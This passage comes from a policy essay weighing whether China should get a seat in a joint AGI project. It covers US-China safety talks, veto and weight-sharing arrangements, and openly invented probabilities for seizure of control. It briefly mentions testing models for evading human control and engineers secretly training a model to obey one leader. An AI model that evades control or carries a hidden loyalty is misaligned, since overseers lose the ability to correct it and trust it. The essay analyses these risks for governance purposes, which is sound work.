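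Even so, WAICO has pooled very little that would help China build AGI. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own. If every country except the United States gave its AI chips to China, the combined stock would still be less than two-fifths of the American one. For now, China would run any rival AGI project, and the other countries involved would be its customers.

A strict democracy test for membership could do more to create a rival bloc than excluding China would. It would shut out the Emirates, Qatar and Singapore, which have capital, and India, which has many engineers. China will probably have an AGI programme whatever the project decides, but these states have not committed to helping China build it. Moving to China's side would be difficult for them because their data centres rely on American chips. They would be more likely to do so anyway if the project had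 told them that they could never join.

### Cooperation without shared control

The United States and China are also trying to reduce AI risks without sharing control of the technology. They agreed to set up a dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and during Xi's visit to Washington in September they added a channel for AI incidents. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident, although the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

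The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they would work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). The most specific joint commitment, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it, is that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

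Trump and Xi remained far apart on wider rules. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The two governments can evidently discuss safety while the United States tries to slow China down, so talks do not depend on shared ownership.

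Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Each country would instead improve its own safeguards to avoid a disaster at home. Officials and experts would compare what they know about emerging threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control.

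The exchanges would also help each government judge how well the other understood the risks. Detailed questions would soon show an American official whether Chinese counterparts had thought about a danger they said they took seriously. Sheehan expects that without such contact, leaders in each country will assume the other is ignoring safety to win the race. He would end the talks if China treated safety only as something to trade for chips.

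This could make a rival more careful without giving it a vote, but it would do much less to ease the rival's fear of domination. If Chinese officials learned that an American AGI project was well run and likely to succeed, they might worry about it more. They would still have the motive for preventive attack that Goldstein and Salib describe, because safe AGI in American hands could threaten China as much as unsafe AGI.

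The danger also depends on what the two sides tell each other. Using a model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions. Officials could reduce this danger by discussing how they test models but not how well the models perform. Sheehan would treat his approach as a starting point and says it may prove insufficient.

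### Whether inclusion would help China's own programme

Opponents of inclusion argue that China would join the project and keep its own programme. There are many precedents for this in international projects. China, for example, is a full member of the ITER fusion project and is entitled to the technology it develops, but it has also run its own experimental fusion reactor since 2006 and is building another. The United States and European countries have national fusion programmes too, so democracies also hedge in this way.

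Membership can also speed up a national programme. The Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang was a deputy director of the Dubna institute in the late 1950s. He returned home in 1960 and soon joined the team that built China's first atomic bomb, tested in 1964. Other Chinese physicists also went from Dubna to the bomb programme. BeiDou's engineers bought atomic clocks from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo, when China could not yet make good enough ones itself.

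AI knowledge would be even harder to confine to the joint project. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. He would still share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But researchers may not know these numbers until after sharing it. A member of a joint AGI project would also learn far more than a participant in safety talks.

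Chip sales hint at how China might respond to a late invitation. The United States allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them as China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. China was paying for a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so it might have wanted independence anyway. But Chinese companies also learned from American restrictions that Washington can cut off sales. If that is why they order so few H200s, shutting China out has made it less willing to accept a later offer.

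The value of offering China a seat depends on how likely it is to accept and what it would do next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 30% chance of accepting, and that as a member it would be equally likely to end its own programme or continue it. The offer then has a 15% chance of removing a rival and a 15% chance of helping one. If China were 80% likely to continue, those chances would be 6% and 24%. Leaving aside any other benefits of membership, the offer would then be worthwhile only if removing a rival did more than four times as much good as helping one did harm. Good verification would raise the chance of removing a rival, because China would find it harder to keep a hidden project.

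These figures don't account for the benefits of an offer that China refuses. A fair offer would still make it harder for Beijing to tell Brazil or Indonesia that the West had shut it out. A continuing Chinese programme also counts as a complete failure in these figures. But a Chinese government that could influence the joint project might keep its own laboratories and feel less pressure to cut corners in them, just as ITER's members do not race to finish their national reactors regardless of the consequences.

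How much a seat would reassure China depends on what comes with it. A vote lets China object, but it offers little protection if the United States later ignores the board. A copy of the weights would protect China better, but it would also help a Chinese programme the most. The members could look for protections that do not transfer technology, such as a veto over deployment or a share of the key needed to decrypt the weights, but Forethought's plan offers China neither.

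## When inclusion spreads power and when it concentrates it

If China had a vote but not the technology, it could stop other members but not act alone, which would reduce the danger that someone uses AGI to seize control. A copy of the weights would increase that danger by letting China act alone.

### Required consent and separate copies

Suppose the probability that an unchecked leader with AGI would use it to seize lasting control is 5% in a democracy and 40% in an autocracy. These probabilities, and the others in the calculations that follow, are invented.

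Suppose a democracy's leader has a 5% chance of wanting to seize control, and an autocracy's leader has an independent 40% chance. If the democracy builds AGI alone, the danger is 5%. If the two countries share control and neither can act without the other's consent, both leaders must want to seize control, so the danger falls to 2% (5% × 40%). If each country has a working copy and can act alone, one willing leader is enough, and the danger rises to 43% (1 − 0.95 × 0.60).

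| Who controls the AGI | Everyone must consent | Anyone can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| One democracy | 5% | 5% |
| Two democracies | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 2% | 43% |
| Two democracies and an autocracy | 0.1% | 46% |

Even a very dangerous partner reduces the risk if all it can do is refuse. An autocrat with a 90% chance of seizing control would lower the risk from 5% to 4.5%. But his veto helps much less when other governments can already refuse. Adding the autocrat with a 40% chance to one democracy lowers the risk by three percentage points, while adding him to two democracies lowers it by only 0.15. Giving him a separate copy of the weights raises the risk by more than 35 points in both cases. A coalition that already includes several reliable democracies therefore gains little from an autocracy's veto, and sharing the weights with it is just as dangerous.

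### What collusion does to the numbers

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each leader decides independently. But a willing autocrat could make the democratic leader an offer, such as help against opponents at home or a division of the world into two spheres. The danger is then 40% times the chance that the democratic leader accepts. If that chance is 20%, the danger is 8%, compared with 5% if the democracy had built AGI alone. The two dangers are equal when the chance is 12.5%, so requiring both leaders' consent stops being a safeguard once a willing partner makes the democratic leader two and a half times as likely to join in.

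Democracies can collude too. If an ally relied on American troops for its defence, it might go along with an American president half the time. The danger would then be 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, slightly more than with an autocrat who decided independently. China's veto might be a better check on the United States than Canada's, because China would have strong reasons to refuse an American plan to dominate the world, but it would be a poor check on a plan that gave China half.

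Larger groups do not solve this problem. If six of nine democratic leaders had to agree to a seizure of control, and each had an independent 5% chance of being willing, the probability of a seizure would be about one in 870,000. That figure is unreliable because a war scare or an American threat could change all nine leaders' minds at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a crisis in which every ally would follow the United States. If the American president has a 5% chance of wanting to seize control, the probability of a seizure is at least 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, which is more than 400 times higher than the first estimate.

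### Comparing inclusion with exclusion

An excluded state might build its own AGI and win, or a member might leave the project and win using what it learned there. A comparison of inclusion and exclusion has to count both risks, along with internal capture, in which someone inside the project takes it over.

Suppose internal capture has a 6% chance of happening if the autocracy is a member and a 10% chance if it is not. These figures are higher than the 2% and 5% above because a leader could also ignore the board and send soldiers to the data centres. Suppose also that a member has an 8% chance of breaking away and winning, while an excluded state has a 60% chance of building a rival, which then has a 10% chance of winning. The total danger is 6% + 8% = 14% with inclusion and 10% + (60% × 10%) = 16% with exclusion.

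Inclusion is slightly safer on these numbers. If the rival had only a 5% chance of winning, exclusion would be safer, with a total risk of 13%. Inclusion is safer only if the rival's chance of winning is above about 6.7%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a few percentage points. Adding the probabilities assumes that the two disasters cannot both happen. If they are independent, the totals fall slightly but their order stays the same.

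The 8% could be a 40% chance that the member continues alone, multiplied by a 20% chance that it then wins. Governments could influence these two chances separately. The 20% is twice the outside rival's chance of winning, because a member would start with the project's methods. The table also uses an earlier illustration, in which China was 95% likely to pursue its own AGI if excluded and 80% likely even with a seat.

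| Assumptions | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6% + (40% × 20%) = 14% | 10% + (60% × 10%) = 16% |
| The outside rival is half as likely to win | 14% | 10% + (60% × 5%) = 13% |
| China usually continues alone, inside or outside | 6% + (80% × 20%) = 22% | 10% + (95% × 10%) = 19.5% |
| The same, but membership gives it no technical help | 6% + (80% × 10%) = 14% | 19.5% |

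If China would probably keep its own programme anyway, the case for giving it a seat depends heavily on how little it would learn from having one. None of these totals includes accidents. If exclusion led to a race that added two percentage points to the chance of someone losing control of an AI, the total for exclusion in the second row would rise from 13% to 15%, and inclusion would be safer again.

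### Counting repression separately

Membership could also strengthen an authoritarian government at home. This harm is hard to include in the same total, because it affects the government's own citizens even if nobody ever dominates the world. Only the increase caused by membership counts, since China would still use its own AI for surveillance if it were excluded.

China has about 17% of the world's people. If living under the Communist Party were as bad for each person as living under a global dictatorship, inclusion's two-point advantage in the starting figures would disappear once membership raised the party's chance of long-term survival by about 12 percentage points. But a global dictatorship could be much worse, because no free country would remain to help its victims or take them in. If it were ten times as bad per person, no increase in the party's chance of survival could outweigh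 that advantage.

Repression in the United Arab Emirates would barely change the same sum, because the country has only about 0.1% of the world's people. The founders might still refuse to help the Emirati government jail its critics because they think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who takes that view would first set a limit on repression, then compare the other dangers only among arrangements that stay within it.

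### The case for a coalition of democracies

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. Each government would fear that the others might disempower it, so it would demand checks and balances. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

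The second reason applies to boards that decide by majority. If three democratic leaders each have a 5% chance of wanting to seize control, the chance that at least two do is 0.7%. Replacing one of them with the autocrat, whose chance is 40%, raises it to about 4%. So an autocracy reduces the danger when its consent is required in addition to the democracies', but increases it when it replaces a democracy on a board that decides by majority. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has a majority by itself, so the median leader matters only for the major decisions that need other founders' agreement.

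A companion note by Forethought adds an argument about moral diversity. Moving from one person in charge to a government that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from a few hundred million people to all eight billion adds only about one more. The arithmetic holds for MacAskill's nine founding countries, which have about 760 million people. But a headcount understates the loss of diversity, because the people left out include nearly everyone in China, India and Africa, and with them whole religious and philosophical traditions. The argument is still strong against autocracy, and it also weakens the case for giving an authoritarian government a vote, since one party or family would cast that vote for everyone in the country.

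The companion note also cites a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% thought so. This is evidence against a worldwide democracy, which would give these people votes. It is less relevant to whether China should have a seat, because the party would decide China's vote whatever its citizens thought. The 31% figure is high enough that a coalition of democracies should plan for one of its members electing a would-be autocrat.

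MacAskill's conclusion depends on the democracies being able to restrain one another without China. If their vetoes kept the risk of internal capture to only 6% with China excluded, the total danger would be 12%, and exclusion would be safer than inclusion. If the United States could ignore its allies, for example by defeating the safeguards on the weights, the case for their coalition would be much weaker.

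### Democratic coordination before global coordination

Amodei puts coordination among democracies ahead of coordination with China. He is discussing how fast companies should develop AI and does not propose a joint AGI project, but he faces the same choice about whom to involve and when. In September 2026 he proposed three steps. First, AI companies would bring in outside evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order".

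Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed down more, he argues in remarks quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies were preventing, and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. In November he called for coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls, and described a pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

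His company, Anthropic, takes a similar position in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their existing advantage in computing power. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so it is not neutral, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

In the comparison above, export controls reduce the rival's chance of winning, and exclusion becomes the safer choice if they cut it from 10% to 5%. Amodei's approach therefore makes sense if the democracies can keep a large lead and use the time well, though his critics dispute both conditions.

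Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan depends on safety taking a long time and on China showing restraint in return. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects from the opposite side that even Amodei's slowdown would help Beijing.

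The size of the lead may also be the wrong thing to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and move the drones into place. If he is right, a Chinese rival a few months ahead would be unlikely to win, which makes exclusion look safer. But he also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. In the starting figures, halving the rival's chance of winning removes three percentage points of danger. The controls that achieved this would make exclusion worse if they added more than three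 points of comparable danger from war.

Amodei's language might make the third step harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them, but acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders. Shultz adds that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

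Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) raises a different objection, this one to an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate regulation and share chips. Ryan argues that a closed group cannot verify what happens outside it, although an engineered disease or an AI that escapes control would not stop at its borders. He adds that such a group asks other countries to follow rules they had no part in writing. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. This is a good argument for including China in inspections and in setting safety standards, but a weaker one for giving it a vote over AGI, because the IAEA inspects countries without giving them any control over nuclear weapons.

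### A balance of power

Goldstein and Salib would give both the United States and China a working model, which is the arrangement that had a 43% danger in the first calculation. They would reply that an attempt to seize control would fail because the other government would have the same model and about as much computing power to run it. If only 5% of attempts succeeded against an equal rival, the danger would be 43% × 5%, or about 2%, which is about the same as with required consent. If 20% succeeded, it would be almost 9%. Sharing is safer than leaving AGI to one democracy only if fewer than about 12% of attempts would succeed.

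Their case therefore depends on whether AI makes it easier to attack or to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear deterrence with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, because a country that struck first could expect the other to destroy it in return. Equal AI systems might not provide the same protection. A government that disabled its rival's data centres in the first hour of an attack could leave the rival unable to run its copy of the model. Spreading the chips over many sites would help but would also make inspection harder.

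A balance might also be possible without a shared laboratory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If this threat halved the risk of internal capture in a project that excluded China, from 10% to 5%, the total danger of exclusion would fall from 16% to 11%. This assumes that sabotage works and does not start a larger war, and Goldstein and Salib note that experts hotly dispute whether a country could disable its rival's AI that way. It also assumes that rivals, judging largely from outside, can distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary research.

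### Between full membership and exclusion

Members could offer China some of these benefits and withhold others. Each arrangement in the table changes both the chance of internal capture and the danger from China acting alone.

| Arrangement | Internal capture | China acts alone and wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 10% | 60% × 10% | 16% |
| Income without votes | 10% | 50% × 10% | 15% |
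| Hosted access | 10% | 50% × 12% | 16% |
| A veto over a few decisions | 6% | 50% × 12% | 12% |
| Full membership | 6% | 40% × 20% | 14% |

**Income without votes** is the easiest option to offer. It does nothing to prevent internal capture, so it helps only by making a rival less likely. In this example, it would have to cut the chance of a rival from 60% to 40% to be as safe as full membership. Forethought's plan seems unlikely to achieve this with China. If the project made $1 trillion a year, China's 0.9% share would be $9 billion, or about 0.05% of its economy. Beijing would not give up an independent AGI programme for that amount, and the money could help pay for a secret one.

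Income could do more to keep smaller states from helping China. Bahrain or Kazakhstan could not build AGI alone, so they would give up very little independence by accepting a share of the profits. The project would also compete with China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has open membership. By paying non-members, the project could win over some of the same states while keeping its votes for members.

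**Hosted access** through an API would give Chinese companies and hospitals less reason to want a national alternative, but it would not reassure a government that feared domination, since the operator could cut off access. The members could make this harder by requiring a two-thirds vote for suspension. Access would also help a rival a little, because companies can train their own models on the answers (distillation), which Amodei wants governments to restrict. And it would create most of the risk of domestic repression without giving China any power to stop an abuse by the United States. Hosted access is probably the worst of the four options for China, though it could be one of the best for a small country that is not very repressive.

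**A veto over a few decisions** is the most promising way to get China's consent without sharing the technology. It could cover changing whom the AI obeys, using it to attack another state, and releasing its weights. None of these could happen unless China agreed, so a deadlock would leave the AI's instructions unchanged and its weights unreleased. China should have no veto over safety pauses, inspections, penalties for its own violations or the rules against repression, because it could use that veto to protect itself.

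China would need to know what the project was doing to be able to use its veto. A promise that the model obeys the whole board is worthless if American engineers have secretly trained it to obey the president. Chinese experts would need to test the model and examine its training records, perhaps at a site where they could ask questions but not take anything away. They would still learn something about how the project worked, which is why China's chance of winning alone is slightly higher in the table than it would be if China were excluded.

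Taiwan would be the hardest part of the list to agree on. China considers the island its own territory, so it could treat the use of AI to defend Taiwan as an attack on China. The United States would probably refuse to sign if the veto covered that use, and China might refuse if the treaty explicitly excluded it. The members could define an attack by where the AI caused damage, for example in mainland China, and leave both governments' claims to Taiwan out of the text. They would also have to make the veto hard to ignore. If the United States could override it without losing anything, the risk of internal capture would return to 10% and the total danger to 16%, the same as with exclusion.

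**Phased entry** would start with limited rights and add others as China met its obligations. The first phase could begin without a treaty. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to share concerns about losing control of AI and discuss how to moderate its pace. The Institute for Progress proposes that countries with national AI institutes work together on risk guidelines and verification. China could then receive income once inspectors had accounted for its large data centres. It could gain a limited veto after a period without serious violations, and perhaps a full vote later.

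States could also join in the opposite order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving the United States and China the first seats on an executive council and letting other influential states join them later. The council would stay small so that it could respond quickly. Starting with these two countries suits an agreement to stop development, because either could otherwise continue on its own. In a joint project, however, the first members would learn the methods, so it is safer to wait until the others have joined before admitting the state most likely to break away.

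But a slow schedule may amount to exclusion. If entry takes five years and the project builds AGI in two, China has no veto when it matters most and has the same reasons to build a rival in the meantime. The founders would also need China less once they had AGI, so China would have good reason to doubt that they would keep their promise.

Tying the phases to the project's progress would make the offer more credible. For example, the treaty could ban the project from training a model able to automate most AI research until China's limited veto had taken effect. If China met the agreed conditions, the veto would begin automatically unless two-thirds of the founders found a violation. If China failed to meet them, the founders could proceed without China after a fixed period, so China could not stall the project by refusing inspections. China might still behave well only until it had the veto,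 so inspections would have to continue afterwards.
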